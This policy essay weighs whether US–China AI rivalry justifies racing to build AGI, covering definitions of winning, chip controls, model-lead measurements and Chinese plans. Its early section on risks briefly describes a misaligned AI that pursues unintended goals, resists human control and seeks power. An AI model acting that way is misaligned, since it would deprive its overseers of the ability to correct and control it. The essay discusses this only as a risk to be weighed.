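# Competing with China in AI without racing to AGI

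## The rivalry, the race to AGI and the step from one to the other

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat it as a source of wealth, military strength and political influence. They compete over the chips that AI runs on, the quality of their models, foreign customers and military uses. Many American officials, company leaders and commentators conclude from this competition that the United States must build artificial general intelligence before China does, and as fast as possible. Some critics of that conclusion take the rivalry just as seriously as its supporters do.

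Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every domain. People use both terms loosely. In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, includes self-improvement in his definition of AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires only top human performance on most cognitive tasks, and notes that a few researchers think AGI has already arrived. The Trump administration prefers "superintelligence" as a name for the technology in general.

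Companies move towards AGI through frontier development, which means training models more capable than any that exist. A country's lead is how far its best models are ahead of the other country's, usually measured in months. A lead large enough to let a country dominate the world would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in 2014, called a decisive strategic advantage.

Fast development can cause harm through misalignment or operational accidents. A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, and the extreme fear is that such a system would resist human control and seek power for itself. An operational accident can happen without any unintended goal, when a deployed system fails or when people misread it or trust it too much. For example, leaders in a military crisis might rely on a model's judgement without seeing its limits.

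### What the two countries compete over

Specialised chips supply compute, the processing power that companies need to train and run AI. The United States uses export controls, legal limits on selling technology abroad, to keep the most advanced chips out of China. Beijing's own leverage comes from raw materials. In October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce announced that products containing as little as 0.1 per cent Chinese heavy rare earths would fall under Chinese jurisdiction. Froman concluded that Washington could cut China off from current chips, but that Beijing could make future chips much harder to build.

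The United States has better AI models than China, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. In 2025 David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser, estimated that China was perhaps three to six months behind, and American government testers found that the best American model beat the best Chinese one, DeepSeek V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap looked smaller a year later, when Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the difference in performance between the two countries' top models at 2.7 per cent. Qi (2026) cites this figure in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Qi writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in a small gap, but the figure is Stanford's. It can't be converted into a lead in months, because a few points on a benchmark may represent a few weeks of work or a year of it.

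The contest for customers depends on other qualities. Analysts at the bank JPMorgan, whom Qi quotes, observed that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, came close to the most capable American models in the summer of 2026 while costing much less to use. They judged that the United States still led in capability and that China was competing hard on cost, openness and distribution. The American government wants foreign customers too. On its page for *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House calls for worldwide adoption of American AI systems, hardware and standards.

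According to the AI news site The Decoder, a commission that advises the US Congress found in 2024 that China gives AI a central role in its future military strategy, as a means of exploiting weaknesses in American forces. This is an American reading of Chinese intentions, but an American planner could hardly ignore it.

The rivalry is real, and nearly all of it would continue even if nobody ever built AGI. Countries would still want better chips, cheaper models, more customers and stronger armies.

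### How the argument gets from rivalry to racing

*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), gives the most careful statement of the case for racing, though it rejects that case. It defines an actor as racing to AGI when the actor's main motive in decisions about frontier AI is to speed up its own development and so reach AGI before others. Such an actor avoids anything that would slow its own frontier development, whether rules or voluntary restraint, and tries to slow its competitors. Speed becomes its overriding policy aim, ahead of safety work.

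By that definition, whether a country is racing to AGI depends on how much it will give up for speed. A country can spend heavily on AI, guard its chips and want the best models in the world without racing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four premises behind the view:

1. **AGI is feasible soon.** If it were many decades away, haste would buy little. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts the respondents gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since come down quickly, and many researchers now expect AGI within a decade.
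2. **AGI gives a decisive strategic advantage.** Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not can automate most or all labour. Large numbers of AGI systems working together then speed up research and economic growth, and the resulting economic and technological superiority turns into military superiority.
3. **It matters greatly who gets that advantage.** The usual fear is that an authoritarian state would use it to make its dominance permanent, abolish free elections and entrench totalitarian control.
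4. **The other side is racing, or will.** If China has no plan to build AGI quickly, the United States has no urgent need to get there first.

The rivalry with China supports only part of the argument for racing to AGI. It gives Americans good reason to care which country ends up dominant, and some reason to suspect that China will race. It has no bearing on whether AGI is close, or on whether AGI would let one country dominate others. Those are questions about technology, economics and war, and a strategist can be certain that China is a dangerous competitor without knowing the answer to either.

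The argument depends most on the premise about decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race needs a finish line; people don't usually describe GDP growth as a race, for example. Without a decisive advantage, AI progress would still bring large benefits, but coming second would be much less frightening, because the countries behind could resist the leader together and might eventually catch up.

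Supporters of racing have further arguments, which the two philosophers set out fairly. Aligned AGI (AGI that acts as its users and designers intend) could cure diseases and raise growth, so people would gain from having it earlier. Alignment research may depend on more capable systems, both to study and to use as researchers, in which case slowing frontier development would also slow safety work. AI that improves AI could set off an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which each generation of systems speeds up work on the next, so a small lead at the right moment might become an enormous one.

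Of these arguments, only the one about an intelligence explosion bears directly on the rivalry, because it explains how a lead of a few months might be decisive. The prospect of cures and growth would be a reason for speed even if there were only one country, so it does not show that beating China matters. The point about alignment research, if correct, reduces the downside of going fast.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine whether racing is in a country's own interest. Someone might argue instead that an American victory would be better for the world as a whole, because liberal democracies are less likely to abuse a decisive advantage. That moral claim is harder to establish, since racing would have to benefit everyone and not just the racer. Supporters of the self-interested argument hold that each country does better by racing whatever the other does, a structure game theorists call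 a prisoner's dilemma.

### The view in Washington

The race view received its most explicit official endorsement in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret crash programme that built the first atomic bomb during the Second World War. The Commission described AGI as a system that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that AGI came at the top of the report's 32 recommendations. These do not bind Congress, but Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners in February 2025, described a broad appetite in both parties for outcompeting China.

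The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) in July under the heading "Winning the Race". In the opening quotation, Trump calls achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The introduction compares the contest with the space race. *Noteworthy* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reproduces the introduction with comments from CNAS researchers.

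The plan states a mixed version of the race view. On its *AI Action Plan* site, the administration describes the prize as the largest AI ecosystem, whose owner will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. Building an ecosystem has no finish line, unlike a race for a decisive advantage. The plan also prioritizes evaluations, biosecurity and interpretability (the study of how models work inside), according to the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*. A government that cared only about the speed of frontier development would have little reason to include them.

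Officials had to apply the view in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down and other technology leaders agreed. Trump answered from Ireland on 13 September. He accepted that some regulation was necessary, but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins" (ABC7 San Francisco, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He also suggested that winning would itself help with the risks. Nine days later he rejected "globalist" control of AI and declared that the country would keep racing to become the undisputed leader (Datoc, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

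Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, was blunter about the slowdown and more open to safeguards. On 15 September he ruled out a moratorium on AI because "we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). He thought companies could regulate themselves and slow down if they wished, but in the same remarks he asked for independent auditors and more transparency from developers.

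In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he told Congress that Anthropic's Mythos model was a step towards AGI and that Chinese firms were practising distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. His remedy was more open-source AI from American developers, according to *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026). He refused to let the government shield AI companies from liability (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

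Only some of this is racing in the strict sense. Trump's slogan comes close, since it makes sense only if the winner takes nearly everything. Johnson's auditors and Bessent's insistence on company responsibility do not fit a policy that puts speed above all else. The clearest evidence of racing comes from Trump's meeting with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at the White House later in September, where Trump weighed safety measures directly against the US lead and favored the lead. The two leaders agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, but Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails, for the stated reason that they might cause the United States to lose its leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

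### Three positions

The rivalry is real, although some people hold that it is largely a fiction that serves companies and officials. Governments restrict trade in chips and rare earths at some cost to their own exporters, which they would not do for the sake of a story. Li Yong, a trade researcher in Beijing, told Qi that American companies' talk of slowing down was a packaged narrative for protecting capital. Chinese experts in the same article saw the calls for a slowdown and the refusal of a moratorium as two forms of one effort to contain China. Yet the article also describes, with some satisfaction, how fast Chinese models are catching up. The suspicion of motives has some basis, since OpenAI has cited the AGI race with China to argue against rules on the use of copyrighted material, but self-interested people can describe a real competition.

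The Commission argues that the United States should race because the rivalry is real. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most quoted version of this argument in a 2024 essay that has reportedly influenced American policy circles. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and thought the survival of the free world would be at stake.

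One can also accept that the rivalry is real and think that racing is a bad way to conduct it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant all four premises for the sake of argument and still conclude that racing harms the racer, even one that will probably win. They prefer cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence. Rendall and colleagues warn that the rival may overtake, the race may trigger a war, and humanity may lose control of the systems it builds. The two papers share two authors, so they are closer to one line of argument than to independent support. Without relying on catastrophe, Froman raises a similar doubt by asking whether the United States is racing towards the wrong goal. Froman wonders what the winner could do to put itself in a categorically different position if the other country reached AGI within six months. Meanwhile, China installed about 295,000 industrial robots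 in 2024, and American factories installed about 34,000.

Amodei's proposal belongs with this last group. Along with the slowdown, Amodei asked for stricter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation, so a simple division into hawks and doves would be misleading. Evidence that China is a formidable competitor doesn't rebut this combination of views, because people who hold it already rely on that fact.

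### The questions in order

Anyone designing or judging a national AI strategy has to work through these questions. They are in this order because answers to the earlier ones can make the later ones easier or even unnecessary.

1. What would winning consist of, and would a lead in AGI deliver it?
2. Is China racing to AGI, or competing for something else?
3. Does racing pay once the rival's reaction enters the calculation?
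4. What does speed do to the chances of misalignment and of operational accidents?
5. How much can a country gain by other means: putting AI to work in the economy and the armed forces, denying the rival chips, and protecting its own models from theft? Does any of that still require being first at the frontier?
6. Which limits could two rivals accept and check while they go on competing?

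## Deciding what winning the competition means

People mean at least seven different things by winning the AI race. Some want their country to build AGI first. Others want it to keep the best models, supply most of the world's AI, gain the most productivity, hold the stronger military position or write the rules. A more modest aim is to ensure that no other country can dominate one's own. These aims call for different and sometimes opposite policies, and the United States does well on some aims and badly on others.

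In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre distinguish five races. They see a narrow American lead in innovation and a much weaker position in national security, the economy and the global market. They want to avoid the fifth race, in which both countries cut corners on safety.

### AGI and the best models

The commission that in 2024 urged Congress to race for AGI defined winning as getting there first, and Froman thinks Americans tend to see the contest that way. There is no agreed test for AGI, and Froman doubts it would be obvious when someone reached it. If the few researchers who think AGI has arrived are right, an American company has probably already won this race, but the balance of power has hardly changed.

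Nobody can measure the distance to AGI, so people often compare spending and computing power instead, and the United States is far ahead on both. Brookings compares the about $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026 with the $53 billion that Alibaba plans to spend over three years.

Anthropic defines the aim as a lead in models. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company called for tighter export controls in July 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also thinks democracies can slow down for safety only by as much as they are ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) examines his view at length.

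A lead measured in months can mean two things. The backward-looking gap is the time since American models first became as good as the best Chinese model is now. The forward-looking gap is the time Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model, which requires a forecast. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 estimated both in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), after the Beijing company Moonshot announced its model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

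The US lead can be put at six weeks or at a year without misstating the data, depending on how it is measured. Kimi K3 was about 1.5 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. It was about five months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates general ability from many tests and adjusts for their difficulty. Looking ahead, scaling01 expected Chinese developers to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview between 6.6 and 12.5 months after its release.

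The same confusion arose in April 2026. Stanford's AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed" (Business Today, 2026), while CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Nearly every measure still puts the United States ahead. Epoch AI calculates that China has lagged by an average of seven months since 2023. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that new American restrictions might push the lag to nine months.

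### Customers and rules

David Sacks gave the clearest numerical definition in June 2025, while he was Trump's AI adviser. He said the United States would have won if American technology made up 80 per cent of global compute in five years, according to MeriTalk. A month later he gave the figure as 80 per cent of the market and said it would be a failure if the Chinese company Huawei held that share, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* (2025). Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said "the metric is market share" and suggested counting the tokens, or fragments of text, that models process around the world. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) called that aspirational, because Chinese usage is hard to observe.

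The answer also depends on which product one counts. American firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10 per cent, according to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay reposted by QOSHE. China's position is much stronger in models. Graylin points out in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that four of the six most-used models in April 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. That leaderboard leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Google, so it probably overstates the popularity of cheap models. But the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use was hard to track. It blamed the lack of an American open-weight alternative that was competitive on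 price and performance.

The White House treats setting the rules for AI as a result of winning market share. In *Diffuse and Democratize*, Masoud (2026), a student fellow at Georgetown, thinks the rules spread in other ways, including through development loans, cloud contracts and training for officials. A country that accepts a Chinese-built network may also copy Chinese rules on where data must stay and when the police can see it. Masoud cites a finding by the think tank RAND that China made 32 per cent more announcements of AI cooperation than the United States did. Announcements are easy to make, so the laws and purchasing rules that other governments adopt would be better evidence, though much slower to collect.

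### Productivity, military strength and not being dominated

Economic definitions of winning put adoption ahead of invention. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that power comes from the ability to deploy AI throughout the economy, and suggests that China may already be years ahead. The Brookings scholar Kyle Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are aiming for widespread deployment, not AGI. The natural measure would be how much AI raises output per hour of work, but that is hard to isolate, so people count things like industrial robots. Graylin puts China's share of the world's industrial robot installations at 54 per cent.

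Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, defines the contest in military terms and has argued that "speed wins". Graylin agrees that military strength matters but would measure it by tested systems in the hands of trained units, and notes that the United States can take more than a year to certify a model. No published figure shows which side is ahead. Kahl and Mitre think China has a structural advantage in turning commercial technology into military capability, because the state requires companies to cooperate with the armed forces.

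Bauschard comes closest to the modest definition. He accepts that the United States cannot stop developing AI while China continues, but wants it to have enough capability to deter and defend rather than overwhelming superiority. On this view, a general lead matters little, but a specific gap would matter, such as American systems being unable to detect, counter or recover from Chinese cyberattacks. Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) uses similar language and discusses whether the two powers can compete without the rivalry turning into domination. That position suits a state magazine in the country with the weaker models, but it gives the two governments one aim that both could achieve.

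| Winning means | Finish line | Policy it favours | Who is ahead, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching AGI first | Yes, but with no agreed marker | Compute, energy and talent for frontier companies; speed | United States |
| Keeping the best models | None; every new release reopens the question | Chip controls, security, action against distillation | United States, by months |
| Supplying most of the world's AI | A target such as 80 per cent, which a country can reach and lose again | Exports, cheap open-weight models, loans to poorer countries | United States in compute; China gaining in models |
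| Gaining the most productivity | None | Adoption in industry, retraining | Disputed; China in robots |
| Holding the better military position | None short of war | Faster testing, buying and fielding | Unknown |
| Setting the rules | None, though early standards can last | Standards bodies, finance, training for partners | Unclear |
| Not being dominated | None; a condition to maintain | Deterrence, defences, ability to recover from attack | Both countries meet it |

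Only the definition based on AGI makes arriving first valuable in itself. A country has to sustain the other aims year after year, and fast progress at the frontier is one of several things that help. It helps most with keeping a lead in models, and very little with a factory that lacks the engineers to install software it already owns.

### One chip sale under several definitions

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. If winning means market share, this is a gain, because Nvidia earns money, Chinese developers keep building on American hardware, and Huawei loses customers whose payments would have funded better chips. Krishnan had made the Huawei argument three months earlier to defend chip exports in general.

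If winning means leading in models or reaching AGI first, the same chip sale is a loss, because compute is what Chinese companies lack most. Amodei argued that chip sales defeat even the aim of market share, since they improve the Chinese models that compete with American ones for customers. He was measuring market share by models, while Krishnan was measuring it by chips.

The Foreign Affairs essay adds that the United States could lose on productivity. Chinese companies might use the chips to put cheaper, slightly less advanced AI into machines and factories, and to sell it abroad, while American firms kept the lead in premium services. The military result depends on who ends up with the chips. Under the modest definition, an official would have to ask whether the chips opened or closed a specific gap that one side could exploit. A few thousand chips in a shopping company's data centre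 might not matter.

The decision to allow H200 sales could count as a win for American market share only if Chinese companies bought the chips. Beijing required them to seek approval first, and by Graylin's account, remarks by the US commerce secretary in spring 2026 suggested that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China.

### Whether there is a finish line

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, published by Lawfare, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the race metaphor fails because AI competition has no end point. The space race could end with a flag on the Moon, but in military AI each side keeps adding capabilities and can respond to the other's latest one. They argue that a country could make its victory permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it into submission. If that is the plan, they want officials to say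 so in public.

Arbel and Tokson also argue that racing ahead helps the follower, because AI knowledge leaks through published papers, open models, departing staff, theft and distillation. Even a release that discloses little can help competitors. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it said little about the method, but competitors learned that the approach worked and shifted their own effort to it. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. Those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, whereas much of AI progress consists of ideas and software.

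The evidence supports a weaker version of this. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months on average since January 2026, so followers of all kinds quickly reach the leader's earlier level. But every model at the top of Epoch's index since 2023 has been American, which suggests that leaks help a follower advance without closing the gap. Companies can also reduce leaks. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, November 2026) attributed delays in releasing flagship Chinese models partly to OpenAI's and Anthropic's new blocks on distillation.

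If leaks matter as much as Arbel and Tokson think, the lead in months is a poor guide to how much a country can slow down without losing its lead. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from American chips, models and research. Slower American progress would leave less to copy, so China would slow down as well. They propose measuring the gap that would exist if the United States slowed, which leaderboards don't show.

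The best reply to Arbel and Tokson is that an intelligence explosion, with AI speeding up its own development, would give the race a finish line after all. Simple arithmetic gives this idea some support. By scaling01's estimate, the length of software task that AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a seven-month lead amounts to 1.75 doublings, so the leader's models handle tasks about 3.4 times as long as the follower's. If self-improvement cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would amount to seven doublings, or a factor of 128.

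Arbel and Tokson doubt that such a lead would last. Technologies usually show diminishing returns, and chips, factories and electricity would limit even an AI that wrote better software for itself. They expect the rival to catch up once its own systems begin to improve themselves. That is a good argument against a permanent lead, but a temporary one could still be enormous, as the arithmetic shows. The leader might use it to stop the rival from ever catching up. The leader's actions in those months, whether sabotage, coercion or war, would then decide the competition, rather than the arrival of AGI.

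### How a strategy slips from one definition to another

Sacks's public statements show how easily the meaning of winning shifts. In the June 2025 speech in which he defined it as 80 per cent of global compute, he also wanted the United States to out-innovate China and have far more compute. In January 2026 he warned that 1,200 different state AI laws could cause the country to lose the race, Fortune (2026) reported. In July, after Kimi K3 took first place on a leaderboard for web page coding, he wrote "This is how you lose the AI race". He also criticised bans on data centres and proposals for government approval of new models, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

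These positions can fit together, since better models attract customers. But the alarm in the July argument is based on a benchmark, the remedy is based on a general dislike of regulation, and the market share target from 2025 is missing. Kimi K3 appealed to customers partly because it cost about 40 per cent less than its American competitors and because Moonshot planned to let customers download it. Faster approval of an expensive, closed American model would not reduce either advantage.

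The shift in the definition of winning that matters most for racing is usually from market share to AGI. A speaker begins with something true and measurable, such as the spread of Chinese models through American companies, then calls this losing "the race," a phrase that implies a single prize that can never be won back. The speaker concludes that frontier companies must go faster, although the evidence was about price. A government can also work against the goal it has defined. Axios noted that Washington wanted American firms to gain market share while it demanded a cut of Nvidia's sales to China, which left Nvidia with less to invest.

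Measuring what is easy to count causes a different kind of error. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and its Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. But Moonshot chose the benchmarks, and scaling01 found no cybersecurity tests and little serious mathematics among them. On FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, Kimi K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. British and American government testers also found it far below the frontier in cyber capabilities (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026), which matters more to a military planner than a prize for web pages.

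Critics of the race also have preferred measures of success. Graylin cites 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models as a sign of Chinese success, but downloads are free and a downloaded model may never be used.

### A test for policy documents

Five questions will usually expose an unstated definition of winning:

1. **A lead in what?** The document should name a quantity and a way to measure it. "AI leadership" is not a quantity.
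2. **What result would count as having won, or lost, and by when?** If no result would, the document describes a permanent condition, and a sprint is the wrong plan for it.
3. **Do the danger and the remedy use the same definition?** A loss of customers is no argument for faster frontier training unless the document explains how one would cure the other.
4. **Could both countries succeed?** If they could, the document needs a separate reason for treating every Chinese gain as an American loss.
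5. **Does the argument survive without the word "race"?** Replace it with the definition from the first question and read the paragraph again.

Amodei's case for keeping ahead of China holds up well on the first two questions but less well on the third. Amodei warns that China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies, but the proposed remedy is a lead in models. Bauschard objects that a better model doesn't produce drones by itself. Somebody has to mine the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and get the aircraft to the battlefield, and China is strong in several of those areas. Amodei may still be right about the danger, but the case lacks evidence on how many months of model lead it would take to offset a rival's advantage in building drones.

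## Judging whether China is racing to AGI

The case for an American race to AGI assumes that China is racing too, or soon will be. China plainly wants powerful AI, and several of its companies want AGI. But a country is racing only if its government puts reaching AGI quickly ahead of its other aims, including safety, and the public evidence up to late 2026 doesn't show Beijing doing that. This judgement could go out of date quickly, because the state supports AGI research and Chinese companies are growing more ambitious.

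### What a state-led race would look like

A government racing to AGI would probably concentrate scarce chips at one or two developers and pay for frontier training itself. It would also keep the results secret, stop important researchers from travelling and set officials a target for AGI. Each of these steps could have another explanation. For example, governments also restrict travel because they fear spying. But most of these steps together would be hard to explain without a race.

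According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI, as Silicon Valley understands it, would require. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* notes that Beijing has even limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to help China's own chipmakers. A government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would hardly turn away good chips during a shortage, and in August 2026 the trade paper China Electronics News (2026) still listed insufficient computing power as one of the industry's obstacles. Beijing might still do so if it expected a long contest and didn't want to depend on American suppliers, so the import limits are better evidence against a rush to AGI than against a long-term AGI programme.

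The visible funding for Chinese AI is small by American standards. According to Transformer, Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. State money is harder to trace. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) refers to a 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) investment announced by the state-owned Bank of China, but that total doesn't show how much, if any, will pay for frontier training.

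Rendall and colleagues see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The best Chinese models are unusually open. Zhou (2026) notes in *From Technological Change to Global Governance* that Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 all have public weights, so American laboratories can download and study them. This openness is weaker evidence against a race than it seems, because a company that is behind loses little by publishing and gains customers, and outsiders can't see what it holds back. The evidence would be stronger if Chinese companies kept publishing after taking the lead.

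The evidence on researchers' travel fits a race better. *The three main doctrines* cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. Beijing may have wanted to protect a national AGI effort, or it may have worried about commercial secrets and how its executives would be treated.

### What Chinese plans ask for

China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), set the main national targets in August 2025 with its AI Plus initiative, a programme for putting AI into science, industry, consumption, public services and government. It wants adoption of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the 2030 goal as integrating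 AI across 90 per cent of the economy, but the target is for adoption of these applications, not a share of the economy. The initiative's text never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer.

Local governments have adopted these targets. In its plan for 2026 to 2030, Chongqing's municipal government (2026) repeats the 90 per cent figure and adds a goal of more than 250 billion yuan for the city's core AI industry. To meet these targets, the city's officials have to get AI into use and help local companies grow, and neither target rewards being first to AGI.

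The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature passed in March 2026, complicates this a little. VandeHei counted 52 mentions of AI in it, about five times as many as in the previous plan, and computing power has its own chapter. In listing technologies to encourage, the planners promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Trivium's analysts think the cautious verb "explore" may mean Beijing doubts that scaling up current models is the only route to AGI, or doesn't want to tie national strategy to a contested idea.

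Even the translation is disputed. A commenter on the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* pointed out that the Chinese term has appeared in AI plans since 2017 and may be closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", meaning AI that can do many kinds of work. Another reply was that a five-year plan carries more weight than the 2017 document, because promotion criteria usually follow from it. Both points are reasonable. The phrase gives AGI research some official standing, but unlike the adoption targets, the promise to explore has no date or measure of success.

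Most other readers of the plan also thought the government was concentrating on using AI. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* found that much of the plan's AI text repeats AI Plus almost word for word. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the tone "remarkably subdued" for a country with seven of the world's 28 smartest language models. The plan's call for "extraordinary measures" is the one phrase that suits a race. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) connects the phrase with leadership in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields. Trivium China places it in the section on technological self-reliance, where it would apply to chips at least as much as to models.

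### The case that China is competing for something else

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, makes the best-known case against the claim that China is racing to AGI. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) concludes, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a 2025 article in The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued that most influential policy advisers in China did not expect AGI soon and saw current methods as a promising step that would probably not be enough. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no national AGI target and no sign of a Manhattan-type project, and thought the race to AGI was between American companies.

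The five-year plan came out after their article, but its vague clause on AGI does not overturn their argument. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment gave a similar account in September 2026. He told the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Xi Jinping sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries. Sheehan thinks AI is now the technology China's leaders care about most, but that they don't treat each advance as a sign that AGI is near.

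Brookings describes Chinese developers as racing for efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. DeepSeek's V3.2, for example, nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on complex reasoning, probably with far less compute, using a method that lets it attend to only part of its input. Moonshot found a way to train a model with very low-precision numbers, which take up less memory. The physical products include robots, self-driving taxis and phones that operate apps for their owners.

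Brookings attributes this approach partly to government policy and partly to a lack of chips and money. If Chinese leaders prefer useful applications to AGI, more chips would mean more applications. But if companies are focusing on applications only because they lack chips and money, more chips could lead to much larger training runs aimed at AGI. We can't tell which would happen from the companies' present behaviour, because nobody has seen what they would do with plenty of compute.

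### The case that China is pursuing AGI too

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, agrees that China is ahead in spreading AI through society but denies that it has given up on AGI. CSET's researchers find that the Chinese state supports both aims at once and invests in several technical routes to AGI. Besides large language models, these include:

- brain-inspired AI, which borrows from the way brains work;
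- hybrid systems that connect human brains to computers;
- embodied AI, which learns continuously from the physical world through robots and other devices.

Several leading Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the approach most likely to produce an early form of AGI. According to CSET, they have already taken steps to try it on the scale of a whole city.

An American analyst would naturally class humanoid robots as applications of AI, as Brookings does, but a scientist who believes that intelligence has to develop through contact with the physical world would see the same robots as AGI research. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati expected Chinese planners to bet heavily on robots, humanoids and brain-computer interfaces, which match two of CSET's routes. Counting mentions of AGI in official documents could therefore miss a good deal of AGI research.

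CSET's evidence refutes the claim that China has no interest in AGI, which some critics of the race story come close to making, but it doesn't show that China is racing. A state that spreads its money across several methods, some of them slow and unproven, looks more like it is investing for the long term than trying to reach AGI first.

Company ambitions are harder to dismiss. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, privately told investors in May 2026 that he was devoted to building AGI, according to a leaked transcript that Thompson cites. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, and the company Moonshot have also named AGI as a goal. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads work on Xiaomi's AI model, told officials and investors at a state-backed forum that there was now a workable path to "self-evolution", meaning AI that improves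 itself. By November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

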